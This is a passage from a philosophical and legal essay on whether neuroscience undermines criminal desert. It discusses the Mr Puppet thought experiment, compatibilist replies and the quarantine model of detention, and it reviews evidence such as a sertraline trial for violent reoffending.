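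The fourth premise is a forecast. Every influence on a person, from his genes to his grandmother's advice, has to act through his brain, and Greene and Cohen expect scanners to let people watch this happen. They imagine a slow-motion film of your brain as you choose between soup and salad. Neurons that move you toward soup are red, those that move you toward salad are blue, and you can see the moment when the blue activity overtakes the red. Fileva and Tresan reply that perhaps it does so because you choose the salad. This reply works only if choosing is something other than neural activity, which is the belief that Greene and Cohen are attacking. A compatibilist can reply more simply that the film shows you choosing salad. Nobody has yet shown jurors anything like this film. The jury that sentenced Brian Dugan to death heard a good deal about his brain, but one trial is little evidence of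 how people would react to a complete account.

### Mr Puppet

Greene and Cohen rely most heavily on a thought experiment adapted from *The Boys from Brazil*, a film in which Nazis raise clones of Hitler and recreate the events of his childhood. In their version, scientists use the same method to produce a man, Mr Puppet, who commits a murder when a drug deal goes wrong. At his trial, the defence calls the lead scientist, who testifies to having designed Mr Puppet.

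The scientist selected every gene in Mr Puppet's body and scripted every significant event in his life. The scientist chose a mother who would let him cry for hours before picking him up, and chose his relatives, teachers, friends and enemies and told them exactly how to treat him. Some details did not go to plan. Mr Puppet was meant to start writing angry letters to his dead father at 14, but he had written four by the end of his thirteenth year, perhaps because of some changes to his eighth chromosome. Still, the scientist's plans work for 95% of the people the scientist designs, and the scientist tells the court that Mr Puppet, the accused, deserves none of the credit.

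Greene and Cohen expect readers to fear Mr Puppet and want him off the streets, but to pity him more than they condemn him. Yet a court would find him fully responsible, because he is as rational as other murderers and his own beliefs and desires produced the killing. Greene and Cohen infer that people care not only about rationality but also about whether forces beyond a man's control made him what he is. They argue that such forces made everyone what they are, so we are all puppets in that sense. The state of the universe 10,000 years ago, the laws of physics and some random quantum events were together enough to produce every murder.

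According to Pomona College's *Modern Incompatibilism* (2020), notes for a course in the philosophy of law, this seems to be their main argument, and they have no other way to show that people are incompatibilists deep down. The reason Mr Puppet seems less guilty therefore matters a great deal.

One obvious answer is that Mr Puppet had a designer and other murderers did not. A designer's control differs from ordinary causation because the designer aims at a particular outcome. If Mr Puppet had begun to turn out well, the scientist could have hired a crueller teacher. A boy in a rough neighbourhood doesn't get worse friends whenever he starts to improve, so a lucky meeting or a good book might have changed an ordinary murderer's life.

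Greene and Cohen answer that the existence of a designer only proves how strong the forces were. They argue that Mr Puppet's freedom depends on whether he controlled those forces, not on whether somebody else did. Critics concede this surprisingly often. Fileva and Tresan accept that a tumour can reduce responsibility as much as a manipulator can. Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, likewise argued in 1973 that if a man comes to believe that Mao is God, his responsibility is the same whether the cause is a mad scientist, a brain haemorrhage or tainted meat. And if determinism is true, the lucky meeting that might have saved the ordinary murderer was never going to happen.

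The scientist's role may still explain why readers react as they do. A reader who blames the scientist for arranging a murder may blame Mr Puppet less. But one person's guilt need not reduce another's, as the convictions of both Mattis and Watt showed. We can test Greene and Cohen's explanation by imagining a man who got the same genes, the same neglectful mother and the same friends by chance. Courts regularly convict men with terrible childhoods, and most people seem to accept this, even if they feel some pity. Perhaps those people are inconsistent. Or perhaps much of the reaction to Mr Puppet was due to the scientist, in which case the example doesn't show that people are incompatibilists.

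Fileva and Tresan grant that Mr Puppet is not fully responsible but deny that ordinary causes reduce a person's ability to choose in the way that his did. Their example is Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, two brilliant and wealthy teenagers who murdered a 14-year-old boy in 1924. Neither had a history of family violence or delinquent friends, and Fileva and Tresan find it incredible that the pair could not help killing him. The example counts against the claim that poverty or abuse lies behind every crime, but not against a complete causal account, which would include the causes of Leopold and Loeb's decision whether or not anybody would have listed them as risk factors. The concession about Mr Puppet also creates a problem for them. He can reason as well as other murderers, so if he is less responsible than they are, it can't be because he reasons badly.

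A compatibilist would do better to call Mr Puppet guilty. He knew what he was doing, could have weighed reasons against it, and killed someone anyway. Some people will find this verdict harsh, and Greene and Cohen think it becomes harder to accept as one learns more about his life. But they admit that describing him differently could change readers' intuitions, so the example alone cannot settle much.

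### Whether a mechanism leaves reasons any work

Greene and Cohen accept that Mr Puppet acted on his beliefs and desires. An older argument would imply that he did not. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), which Watson reprints, the philosopher Norman Malcolm imagines a theory of the nervous system that explains and predicts every movement of the human body, except those caused by something outside pushing or pulling it. The theory mentions only physical states and laws, not purposes.

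The wind blows a man's hat onto the roof, and he climbs a ladder. The ordinary explanation is that he wants his hat and believes he has to climb to get it. Malcolm observes that no experiment could refute the rule of folk psychology behind this explanation. If nothing interfered and the man still stayed on the ground, it would not be true that he wanted his hat back. Neuroscience therefore cannot prove the rule false, but it might prove that the rule never applies to anyone.

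Malcolm thinks a complete theory would do that. If the state of the man's nerves was enough to move him up the ladder, he would have gone up in the same way without any wish to recover his hat. Malcolm compares this to a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden motor opens the door. We can't say the man opened the door, because nothing he did made any difference. If another motor turns the knob, he didn't turn the knob either. In a completely mechanical body, the nerves produce every movement as the motors do in this example, so the man himself does nothing.

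Asserting something is an intentional act, so if nobody acts intentionally, nobody can assert that the theory is true or have grounds for believing it. Malcolm calls this a harsh and perhaps insoluble contradiction, but he does not claim that it makes the theory false. In a postscript, he admits that he is not entirely convinced that the two kinds of explanation exclude each other.

His doubt seems justified. The motor in the door is separate from the man's hand, so it would have opened the door whatever he did. The man's wish for his hat may not be separate from his brain. Malcolm dismisses the idea that the wish is a brain state as meaningless, because wishes don't have locations. But his opponent needs only the weaker claim that the man could not have lacked the wish while his brain was in exactly that state. If that is true, then without the wish his brain would have been in a different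 state, and he might well have stayed on the ground. It no longer follows that he would have climbed anyway, though whether the wish is a real cause of the climb is a further question.

### Two explanations of one act

Dennett replied to Malcolm in *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), also in Watson's anthology. He begins with cases in which a mechanical explanation does seem to replace one based on reasons. In one, someone delivers what looks like a well-aimed kick, but a doctor shows that an epileptic discharge moved the leg. In the other, a man never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects hatred and a friend suspects a bet, until a surgeon finds a tiny injury in the speech area of the man's brain. In both cases we stop looking for reasons and stop blaming the person.

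Dennett thinks these examples mislead because the mechanism in each is a breakdown. He describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. One could trace the electricity through the machine, read the program and assume that the machine is working properly, or treat the computer as a rational player and ask what a good move would be. Dennett calls the last way the intentional stance. The electrical explanation is complete, but it doesn't make the others false. Similarly, a calculator's circuits determine that it shows 108 when it multiplies 18 by 6, and 108 is still the right answer.

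On this view, people stop holding someone responsible when the intentional explanation of his behaviour fails, and finding a mechanism does not by itself make it fail. Dennett looks at how a cause takes effect. An argument is a physical cause, since it moves air and eardrums and changes the listener's brain, but it works by giving the listener information. If someone creeps up behind you and yells "flinch, please!", you flinch, but you are not complying with a request, because the noise has bypassed your understanding.

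The Sphex wasp shows how behaviour can look reasonable until someone tests it. She drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches, she drags it back and inspects again, and one wasp did so forty times. Dennett accepts that any finite mechanism, including a person, must be rigid somewhere. This means people are imperfectly rational, which was already well known.

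The account deals well with implanted beliefs, which might seem to require a different principle. Suppose a surgeon gives Tom the false belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. If Tom is otherwise rational, the belief won't last, because he will realise something is wrong as soon as someone asks for the brother's name. If he keeps insisting that he is an only child with an older brother, he is too irrational to be responsible. And if the surgeon has added so many false memories that no sensible person would discover the fraud, Tom has the same excuse as anyone who gets the facts wrong despite being careful.

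A harder test is the Virginia schoolteacher whose tumour grew back. The intentional explanation of his conduct still works. He wanted pornography, believed that others would object, and collected it in secret, which shows that he was responding to information. Yet most people would blame him less after seeing the scan, and it isn't obvious that they would be confused to do so. Dennett could say that the tumour made the teacher much less responsive to the reasons that should have stopped him, even though he still responded to the risk of discovery. That is plausible, but it means that responsibility comes in degrees, and that a court has to ask which reasons a person could respond to, as well as whether he could respond to any.

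Mr Puppet passes every test of this kind, so the existence of a mechanism does not mean he lacks reasons. But Dennett says that the intentional stance is only a precondition of holding someone responsible. A hunter can predict what a tiger will do by asking what would be sensible for it to do, and nobody thinks the tiger deserves punishment. Dennett has a good answer to Malcolm, but it leaves open the larger question of whether someone who acts for reasons deserves to suffer for what they do.

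### Resentment and the objective attitude

P. F. Strawson thought that philosophers on both sides had looked for the basis of desert in the wrong place. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) he starts from how people react to one another. We care very much whether others treat us with goodwill, ill will or indifference, and we respond with what Strawson calls reactive attitudes, such as gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt feelings. Related attitudes include indignation, which is resentment on someone else's behalf, and guilt, which people feel when they have failed to show others proper regard.

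We give up resentment for two kinds of reason. Sometimes we learn that an injury did not express ill will, because the person didn't know he was causing it or somebody pushed him. We still treat him as a responsible adult. At other times we learn something about the person, such as that he is a small child or has lost touch with reality. Then we tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and see him as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. We may still fear, pity, fight or even in some ways love him, but this attitude leaves no room for resenting, forgiving or quarrelling with him.

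Strawson argues on three grounds that the truth of determinism would not be a reason to take the objective attitude to everyone. First, we take that attitude to a particular person because he is incapable of ordinary relationships, never because we have decided that his behaviour, unlike other people's, has determining causes. Determinism does not imply that everyone is incapable of such relationships. Second, human beings could not keep the attitude up towards everyone, since it would end friendship and adult love along with resentment. Third, if we somehow had the choice, the rational way to make it would be to ask whether human life would be richer or poorer, which has nothing to do with determinism.

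The first ground is persuasive, although Strawson supports it by remarking that abnormality cannot be the universal condition. That remark is doubtful because everyone could be incapable of something, even if not everyone can be unusual. His conclusion still holds because a complete causal account of a friendly, truthful person would not reveal that she was secretly deluded.

One reply to the second ground is that a practice may be unfair even if we can't give it up. Greene and Cohen compare blame with our sense of space. Physics has shown that space is curved, but people will probably always find their way around a supermarket as if space were flat. When they launch a spacecraft, they use the correct theory. Similarly, people may never stop resenting each other at home, but they can set resentment aside when they write criminal laws or decide whether to execute someone.

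Strawson can accept part of this, because he says we can take the objective attitude to normal people for a while, including as an aid to policy. But he worries about where this would lead, because it would be hard to see all offenders this way and nobody else, and only the authorities would be in a position to adopt such a policy. That is a serious political worry, but it doesn't show that retribution is fair.

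It may also be possible to give up retribution and keep the other attitudes involved in holding people responsible. Strawson treats the willingness to let an offender suffer as part of the same web of attitudes as indignation. Watson suspects that one could object to that willingness and still hold people responsible, though he finds it unclear what holding a criminal responsible would then amount to. Hostility also does not always come with the respect that Strawson finds in it. Watson describes watching a documentary about an American Nazi whom he loathed and would gladly have seen dead, but whom he did not regard as someone he could reason with.

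Strawson says that people can criticise and change particular reactions from within the practice. A critic of retribution can do this by claiming only that "he couldn't help it", an excuse everyone already accepts, covers more people than we thought.

### Whether anyone could have done otherwise

Whether the excuse applies that widely depends on what "could" means. Watson imagines a member of a nudist club who stays dressed at dinner. If the other members complain, he can't seriously plead determinism. His clothes are not glued on, and nobody is stopping him from taking them off. A phobia of undressing would be a better excuse. An incompatibilist will say that the phobia excuses him because it is a cause he does not control, and that if determinism is true, everyone's actions have such causes. But the phobia may excuse him because it stops his decisions from having any effect. A. J. Ayer,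 another philosopher in Watson's anthology, says that a kleptomaniac, unlike an ordinary thief, steals even if he resolves not to.

Michael Moore, the legal philosopher who asked about the dieter and the cake, builds on this idea in *Mechanical Choices*, a book that defends blame and retribution against neuroscience. List (2023), in a reply of the same title, explains that Moore uses two statements to test whether someone could have acted otherwise: if he had chosen to act otherwise, he would have done so, and if he had wanted to badly enough, he would have chosen to. An addict may pass the first test and fail the second. Both statements can be true in a deterministic world, because they concern what would have happened if the person's choices or wants had been different.

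List's objection is that both can be true of someone who could not possibly have wanted anything else. If determinism is true, he could have wanted something else only if the laws of nature had failed or the universe had begun differently. It seems hollow to tell a prisoner that he deserves his sentence because he would have behaved better under those conditions. Moore might reply that ordinary statements about what people can do don't require us to hold the entire past fixed. That is true of the nudist, but Moore wants to justify making people suffer because they deserve it, which needs more support than a complaint at dinner does.

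List tries to provide a stronger kind of freedom without denying determinism. Suppose a person can be in either of two brain states, A or B. A always leads to a punch and B always leads to a shout. A psychologist who describes both as "angry and deciding what to do" will find two possible outcomes, even though each brain state allows only one. List argues that describing the person as an agent is no less real than describing his brain, because the human sciences can't explain why people vote or keep appointments without treating them as choosing among options, just as biology can't do without ecosystems.

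One objection is that the two futures reflect only the psychologist's ignorance of whether the brain is in A or B. List replies that it is arbitrary to let the lowest level decide what is possible. That is a fair defence of the way psychologists and historians talk, but it does less to justify imprisoning a man for the punch if he was in state A and did nothing to put himself there instead of in B. List does not need it to justify retribution, because he thinks there are independent reasons to reject retribution.

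Measuring free will would not end this dispute, because someone would first have to decide whether desert depends on how well people adjust their conduct to reasons or on their independence from earlier causes. A scale of how well people adjust to reasons could be useful in court, but Mr Puppet might get full marks on it. If the scale measured independence from earlier causes, everybody would score zero once their behaviour had a complete causal account.

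### Doyle and an uninjured man

Suppose the court tries Doyle alongside the man with the healthy brain, who also mistook a phone for a knife and broke a driver's jaw. The neurologist has explained both punches completely.

Greene and Cohen hold that neither man deserves to suffer. They would still let the court treat the two men differently, because they would keep excuses for people whom the law cannot deter, and Doyle may be such a person. If Malcolm's argument succeeded, neither man would have hit anyone, because their arms would merely have moved, and the prosecutor's accusation would be only a noise. The argument would not help Doyle's lawyer, because it would abolish the acquittal along with the charge.

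On Dennett's account, the difference between the men depends on whether information could have changed what each of them did. If the driver had shouted that he was holding a phone, the uninjured man would presumably have lowered his fist. If Doyle would have swung anyway, he is less to blame for the punch. But Hirstein's point about negligence would still apply, because Doyle had time after the earlier assaults to get help.

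Moore would ask whether Doyle would have chosen to hold back if he had wanted to badly enough. If so, on Moore's view, Doyle deserves punishment just as the uninjured man does, though perhaps less of it if holding back has become harder for him. List could agree that both men had a choice and still deny that having a choice is a reason to make either of them suffer.

Strawson would look at how the people around Doyle respond to him. The driver may resent Doyle less after learning that he imagined a knife, since a frightened man has shown less ill will than a vicious one. He may resent the uninjured man less for the same reason. The injury is a different kind of plea, because it suggests that Doyle himself has changed. His brother-in-law, whom he hit over a loan, might decide never to mention money to him again, as one learns not to startle a nervous dog. But Doyle runs a stockroom and can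 explain himself to the police, so the brother-in-law might instead demand an apology, and Doyle might give a sincere one.

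## Replacing punishment with restraint and treatment

In *Hard-Incompatibilist Existentialism*, Pereboom and Caruso describe a criminal justice system that does not treat desert as a reason to punish. They argue on philosophical grounds, not from brain experiments, that no one deserves to suffer simply for having knowingly done wrong. Their proposal still keeps talk of beliefs and intentions, because they would ask offenders why they decided to act as they did and expect them to apologise or change if the answer was poor.

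### From disease to crime

Their proposal is the quarantine model, which would restrain dangerous people as health officials restrain carriers of a disease. Caruso, in *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*, sets out the argument in four steps:

1. Offenders do not deserve to suffer for what they did.
2. Many carriers of dangerous diseases are not to blame for being infected.
3. It is still sometimes permissible to quarantine them, because people have a right to protect themselves and others.
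4. For the same reason, it can be permissible to detain a dangerous offender who does not deserve it.

The right in step 3 is the ordinary right of self-defence, which is narrower than a licence to do whatever benefits society. It applies only to people who pose a threat, and only as far as necessary. Pereboom (2021), in *Crime, Protection, and Compassion*, gives the example of a homeowner who meets an intruder intent on killing him. The homeowner may knock the intruder out with a golf club. But if the intruder trips and the homeowner ties him up, it would be wrong to hit him then, because he is no longer an immediate danger. An offender in custody is like the tied-up intruder. The state may keep him away from people he might hurt, but it has no right to make him suffer as well.

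The state must therefore choose the least restrictive measure that will protect people. Just as nobody quarantines a person with a cold, Caruso (2023), in *Rejecting Retributivism*, would confine only people who pose a serious threat that nothing milder can contain. A persistent shoplifter might have to wear a monitor, and a driver who ignored a stop sign might pay a small fine. The model rules out the death penalty, most American prisons, and holding anyone who is no longer dangerous. Caruso considers a man who beat someone to death but who, after two years of treatment, is almost certain not to reoffend. Under the model, the state would release him, though many people would think two years far too short.

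The state must also try to make detained people safe to release. A society that quarantines a cholera patient benefits from her confinement, so refusing to pay for her medicine would be unfair. Pereboom and Caruso apply the same reasoning to offenders. If treatment fails, the state may hold a dangerous person indefinitely, but it must not make his life worse than security requires.

Health officials need quarantine only when they have failed to prevent an outbreak. Caruso argues that the justice system should likewise put prevention first by addressing causes of crime such as poverty, homelessness, abuse and unequal schooling. *The Big Minority View* (Logan and Prescott, 2025) cites a Brazilian study that assessed 22 features of children's lives that policy might change. Seven years later, the researchers checked 1,905 of the children for criminal convictions. Poverty was the only feature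 with a significant link to conviction, and the researchers estimated that preventing it would avoid nearly a quarter of convictions. The estimate holds only if poverty caused the extra convictions, which such a study cannot fully establish. Reducing poverty would have done little for Doyle, who had a steady job. For him, prevention might have meant clinic staff asking his family about his temper a few months after the fall.

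Pereboom and Caruso disagree about deterrence. A public policy of detaining dangerous people will discourage some crime as a side effect, but Pereboom doubts that it would stop wealthy, calculating offenders such as embezzlers. He would allow penalties somewhat harsher than an offender's own dangerousness warrants, such as fines or a few months in prison, but only if they made deterrence substantially stronger or cheaper and left the offender able to live a reasonably good life.

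This makes the model more practical, but the offender now loses money or liberty partly as an example to others. Pereboom replies that people can owe compensation without deserving to pay it. For example, if he accidentally broke his aunt's vase, he would owe her a new one. Offenders as a group make an expensive justice system necessary, so he thinks they can owe something towards its cost.

### "Criminolytic" treatment

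The model now has advocates outside philosophy. Logan and Prescott, who write from a public health perspective, trace the idea to the American lawyer Clarence Darrow. Darrow complained that a lawyer would give a man with typhoid 60 days in jail and let him out on the last day even if he was worse.

Their article argues for the quarantine model but does not test it, and they acknowledge its problems. The model would depend on accurate forecasts of danger, but several assessment tools already in use would rate only poor to fair by the standards for medical tests. They also worry that people would stop supporting a government that seemed unwilling to punish.

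Logan, Mishra and colleagues, including Caruso, propose a more ambitious plan for treatment in *Challenging the prescientific frameworks of criminal justice* (2026). They use the word "criminolytic" for interventions meant to reduce offending, which range from drugs and brain stimulation to food supplements, talking therapy, exercise and meditation. They would choose among these by combining data on each person's genes, metabolism, gut microbes and brain. This is reasonable in principle, because a treatment that does little on average may help some people a great deal.

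But the article reports no new experiment and cites no trial showing that choosing treatments in this way reduces crime. One of its most striking figures comes from a preliminary study of adults in custody with substance use disorder, which used their gut microbes to predict with 91% accuracy who would respond to exercise. The effects it describes are on mood and distress, not reoffending. Logan and colleagues acknowledge that genetic scores alone are unsuitable for routine clinical use, that brain imaging alone has limited value for predicting risk, and that there is only weak evidence that psychotherapy reduces reoffending. They want the quarantine model to go through "tested implementation". Their evidence is a good reason to run trials, but it would not help a court choose Doyle's treatment from a blood sample.

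They also warn that staff who expect too much of a treatment may blame the offender when it fails. Under quarantine, the failure could also keep him locked up longer.

### Confinement without an end date

C. S. Lewis, in *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* (1949), attacked replacing punishment with treatment. He argued that a deserved sentence has a limit, because a crime deserves only so much punishment, but treatment has no fixed end. The offender is held until the experts treating him declare him cured, or until he is "wise enough to cheat them with apparent success".

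Lewis also feared that ordinary people would lose the standing to object. Anyone can say that a thief's sentence is more than he deserves, but if the only question is whether a treatment works, the experts can answer a protest with statistics. He thought a government that treated crime as a disease might decide that an inconvenient belief, such as Christianity, was a disease too.

The quarantine model has some protection against this because, according to Logan and Prescott, Caruso would make the state prove at regular intervals that an offender is still dangerous. Caruso also argues that belief in desert has been a poor safeguard. The United States imprisons more than 700 people per 100,000, compared with about 70 in Norway, Sweden and Finland, where he thinks people believe less strongly in individual responsibility. The comparison shows that a country committed to desert can still punish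 very harshly. It doesn't show that the commitment causes the harshness, since these countries differ in many other ways and the survey he uses to compare attitudes left out Scandinavia. It also doesn't answer Lewis's point about release dates, which most prisoners in all four countries have.

Existing forms of open-ended confinement suggest that Lewis was right to worry. John Hinckley, who shot a president, was acquitted as insane in 1982 and lived in a psychiatric hospital until 2016. He was not released unconditionally until 2022. People acquitted of minor crimes can also spend a long time in hospital. *Jones v. United States* (1983) concerned a man acquitted as insane after trying to steal a jacket, a crime with a maximum prison sentence of one year. The US Supreme Court ruled that the hospital could keep him beyond that year, until he was no longer mentally ill or no longer dangerous,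 because the sentence he might have received had no bearing on how long he would take to recover.

England and Wales tried preventive detention on a large scale. From 2005, judges could impose a sentence called imprisonment for public protection. The prisoner served a minimum term and then stayed in prison until the Parole Board decided it was safe to release him. Parliament abolished the sentence in 2012, but not for people already serving it. More than a decade later, hundreds of them were still waiting for their first release.

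Requiring the state to prove that a prisoner is dangerous would be better than requiring him to show that he is safe. But the people who decide would still have a strong motive to keep people detained, because a killing by someone they released is likely to become public, while nobody can identify which detained people would have harmed no one.

A maximum period of confinement would help prevent governments from misusing detention. Pereboom and Caruso argue that governments would probably misuse a power to detain people who have committed no crime. The same concern could justify a limit for people who have committed one, although the limit would sometimes force a government to release someone dangerous.

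### A right to be punished

Lewis thought that curing people against their will treats them like infants and domestic animals. The philosopher Herbert Morris argued in 1968 that offenders have a right to be punished, and that this right follows from their right to be treated as persons. Pereboom and Caruso discuss Morris's objection to therapies like the one in *A Clockwork Orange*, which changes a violent criminal without offering him any reason to change. Doctors give him a drug that makes him feel sick while he watches violent films.

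Pereboom and Caruso agree that the state should start with methods that appeal to reasons. In a programme in Vermont's prisons, each offender described one of his crimes to a group, listed what he had thought and felt at the time, and worked with the others to identify the thinking that had led to it. After release, 50% of 28 participants faced new charges, compared with 71% of 96 men who had not taken part, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Pereboom and Caruso would also allow a drug that reduces uncontrollable anger, because a calmer man may respond better to reasons.

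Problem-solving courts already give offenders choices about treatment. In a typical drug court, an offender agrees to treatment and reports regularly to a judge, who can praise him for progress or jail him for a few days if he stops attending. But the court can still impose an ordinary sentence, so drug courts cannot show that treatment would work without the threat of punishment.

These methods respect an offender's ability to reason, but Morris's objection also applies to the grounds for confining him. A fixed sentence sends Doyle to prison for something he chose to do, whereas quarantine confines him for what he might do next, and a court could find him dangerous even if he had cooperated with everything. The legal scholar Michael Corrado makes the related complaint that the model does not distinguish dangerous people who can respond to reasons from those who cannot. Corrado also rejects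 desert, but would impose harsh treatment on people who can respond to reasons, to educate them and deter crime. Lemos (2024) argues in *Free Will Skepticism, Quarantine, and Corrections* that if nobody deserves punishment, there is no reason to think Corrado's system is any better than quarantine.

### How comfortable confinement would have to be

Smilansky argues in *Hard Determinism and Punishment* that a fair version of quarantine would be self-defeating. If nobody deserves confinement, the state has to compensate the people it confines by making their confinement as pleasant as possible. Smilansky calls this "funishment". It would be very expensive and would deter hardly anyone, so more people would commit crimes and the state would have to confine more of them.

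Pereboom and Caruso reply that if nobody fundamentally deserves anything, nobody can demand compensation because they deserve it. That is true, but the example of the broken vase shows that one person can owe another compensation without anyone deserving anything. By the same reasoning, a society that locks a man up for its own safety can owe him compensation, since it takes much more from him than a vase.

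A better reply is that the debt has limits. Pereboom and Caruso would give detained people reasonable comfort and the chance to do something worthwhile, but not a five-star hotel. Smilansky answered in *Pereboom on Punishment* (2017) that even modest comfort would weaken deterrence too much. Pereboom points to Norway, whose prisons he compares to two-star hotels. Crime and reoffending are much lower there than in the United States, though he accepts that the reasons are complex. Norway shows that comfortable prisons need not cause a crime wave, but it isn't a test of quarantine because it uses fixed sentences for most serious crimes.

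The model works less well for people who are dangerous only once. Smilansky's example is a group of relatives who commit murder for an inheritance. Once they have the money, they may pose no further threat, so quarantining them may not be justified. Pereboom would take the money away and perhaps add a short prison term. If this failed to deter others, he could not raise the term to 20 years without breaking his rule that penalties for deterrence must leave people able to live reasonably well.

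### Detaining people who have done nothing

If danger justifies confinement, it isn't obvious why the state should wait for a crime. Pereboom and Caruso imagine a man who has been given, against his will, a drug that makes him virtually certain to murder someone within a week. There is no antidote, and he is too strong for monitoring to work. Most people would support locking him up for the week, although he has done nothing wrong. Pereboom and Caruso then imagine a brain test that could identify a future murderer just as reliably, and concede that their model might let the state detain that person too.

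No such test exists, and most people flagged as violent by a realistic test would never commit the predicted crime. Pereboom and Caruso add that screening might be invasive and that many governments would misuse the power to detain. Better tests would reduce the worry about errors, so the model needs a firmer limit.

Pereboom later adopted a limit on detention from Corrado. If a person has committed no crime and can respond to reasons, the state may detain him only if it can show that he currently intends to harm someone. The test case is Prosenjit Poddar, who told his therapist that he wanted to kill a young woman, Tanya Tarasoff. The therapist wanted Poddar detained, but a supervisor overruled him, and Poddar killed her. California's supreme court later held that the therapist should have warned her. Pereboom thinks the state should have detained Poddar, because it was unfair to leave Tarasoff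 to protect herself.

Smilansky would rather keep the idea of desert to protect innocent people, who do not deserve punishment. Pereboom replies that the police may shoot a man who is about to attack a school even if someone has secretly drugged him. The man does not deserve to be harmed, but the danger he poses justifies it. Desert alone therefore cannot stop a state from detaining people it considers dangerous.

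The limit Pereboom adopts depends on talk of intentions. A scan might have shown that Poddar was prone to violence, but other people with similar brains were not planning to kill Tarasoff. A society that spoke only of brain states could still quarantine dangerous people, but it could not state this limit, which protects those who have done nothing.

### Doyle under each system

Suppose a judge who believes offenders should get the punishment they deserve sentences Doyle to 18 months in prison. The judge considers the broken jaw, Doyle's clean record and the evidence that the fall made it harder for him to hold back. Parole rules might shorten the sentence, but Doyle knows the latest date the prison must release him, even if he is still as quick to hit people as ever.

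Under the quarantine model, the court would assess how dangerous Doyle is and look for the mildest way to protect people from him. The best evidence would be the two earlier assaults, reports from people who work with him, and tests of his self-control, rather than the scan. The court might let him live at home on condition that he wears a monitor, attends treatment and stops driving. It could review the order every six months. If he hit nobody for a year, the state would struggle to justify renewing the order, and he would have spent no time in custody.

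If Doyle attacked someone else, the court might send him to a secure rehabilitation unit. The state would have to prove at each review that he was still dangerous, but that might be easy, because his scars would still be there and doctors have few tested treatments. Six calm months in the unit would be weak evidence of how he would behave in a car park. He could still be there after three years, twice as long as the fixed sentence. A judge might make the final decision on release, but would rely heavily on the staff who assess him. Doyle's sister could tell a sentencing judge that 18 months was too much for one punch, but at a review she would have to dispute a psychologist's estimate of his risk.

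The uninjured man who broke another driver's jaw would probably fare much better. He has hit only one person, and a shout about the phone would have stopped him, so the court might only fine him. Quarantine could therefore restrain Doyle for years and barely restrict a man who seems more to blame. This is consistent with the model, which does not measure blame, but the driver with the broken jaw may find it hard to accept.

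Caruso argues that victims are less vengeful than politicians suppose. He cites a 2016 survey of more than 800 American crime victims, in which six in ten preferred shorter sentences and more spending on prevention and rehabilitation to keeping people in prison for as long as possible. But victims who prefer shorter sentences may still want some punishment. Logan and Prescott suggest restorative justice, which brings offenders and victims together to discuss the harm and, where possible, reconcile. In such a meeting, the man Doyle hit could ask Doyle why he didn't wait to see what was in the man's hand.

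## Choosing an intervention and judging whether it works

Whether the court sentences Doyle or monitors him at home, someone will have to decide what to do about his violence. A doctor could act on his brain with a drug or an electric current. Tesink (2025), in *Neurointerventions for Criminal Offenders*, calls such procedures neurointerventions when they are meant to reduce offending. A psychologist could work with his reasons and skills, for instance by teaching him to look at a man's hand before deciding it holds a knife. Or the court could change his surroundings by stopping him from driving for a while, so that he has no more quarrels over parking spaces.

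Any of these interventions would have to change Doyle's brain to work. But a pill can work even if he has no idea what it is for, while a lesson works only if he understands it and cares enough to use it.

To establish that a treatment works as claimed, researchers have to show that it changes its target, such as a hormone or a habit of thought, and that this change leads to less harm. Many studies show only one of these.

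### An antidepressant for impulsive violence

Sertraline is a common antidepressant, one of the selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs). It makes nerve cells reabsorb serotonin, a chemical messenger, more slowly, so more of it stays between the cells. Researchers had found that impulsive, aggressive people tend to have low levels of a breakdown product of serotonin, and hoped the drug would make such people calmer. In a small pilot study without a placebo, violent men became less impulsive, irritable and angry over three months.

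Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues (2025), in *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)*, tested whether sertraline reduces violent reoffending. They recruited 630 Australian men who had at least two convictions for violence and scored high on an impulsiveness questionnaire. All the men took sertraline for four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned them to continue with it or switch to a placebo, and used court records to see who committed a violent offence in the next 12 months. In that time, 72 of the 319 men assigned to sertraline (22.6%) and 70 of the 311 assigned to placebo (22.5%) committed one.

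The men's own reports would have given a very different impression. After 22 weeks, scores for expressing anger had fallen by 14 points on sertraline, from about 50, and by nearly 17 points on placebo. If everyone had taken the drug, as in the pilot, the researchers would have seen a large improvement and might well have credited it to sertraline. Fewer than half of the men completed these questionnaires, and those who stayed in touch were probably doing better than those who did not.

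Sertraline might still help men who take it reliably, even though the trial found no clear effect across the whole group. By 12 months only about a quarter of the men were still taking their tablets, though the researchers had planned for fewer than 4% to stop. Suppose the drug cuts violent offending by 30% in men who take it, and that half the group was taking it on average. The rate for the whole group would then fall by about 15%, from 22.5% to 19%, which is well within the trial's margin of error. But a court deciding whether to offer sertraline to men like these would learn more from the result for the whole group, because many of them would stop taking it.

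More encouragingly, 28.2% of the sertraline group committed a domestic violence offence over 24 months, compared with 35.7% of the placebo group. However, the researchers decided on this analysis afterwards, the difference was barely statistically significant, and violent offending as a whole did not fall. About half of the domestic violence offences were not classed as violent, because the category includes damaging property and breaching protective orders. The finding justifies another trial, but it gives little support for prescribing the drug.

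The trial also did not test the serotonin theory. The researchers selected men by their convictions and questionnaire scores, not by any sign of low serotonin, so the drug may have targeted a deficit that many of them did not have.

The placebo group also received a lot of help. Staff telephoned the men every week, met them every month, ran a 24-hour crisis line and sometimes went to court with them. *Structured psychiatric care and psychosocial support during placebo participation* (Akpanekpo, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared 285 men on placebo with 149 who had started the initial four weeks of sertraline but left before random assignment. After adjustment for their histories, the men on placebo committed an average of 0.19 fewer violent offences per man over the next year.

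Regular contact with a nurse may well have helped, but the men who left were different from the start. They had an average of 14 previous offences, against 11 for the placebo group, and 35% had been in juvenile detention, against 21%. Statistical adjustment can allow for those differences, but not for the unmeasured reasons why some men stayed in contact and others didn't. Many people whom a court forced into treatment would resemble the men who left, so results from volunteers probably overstate how well a compulsory programme would work.

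### Lowering testosterone

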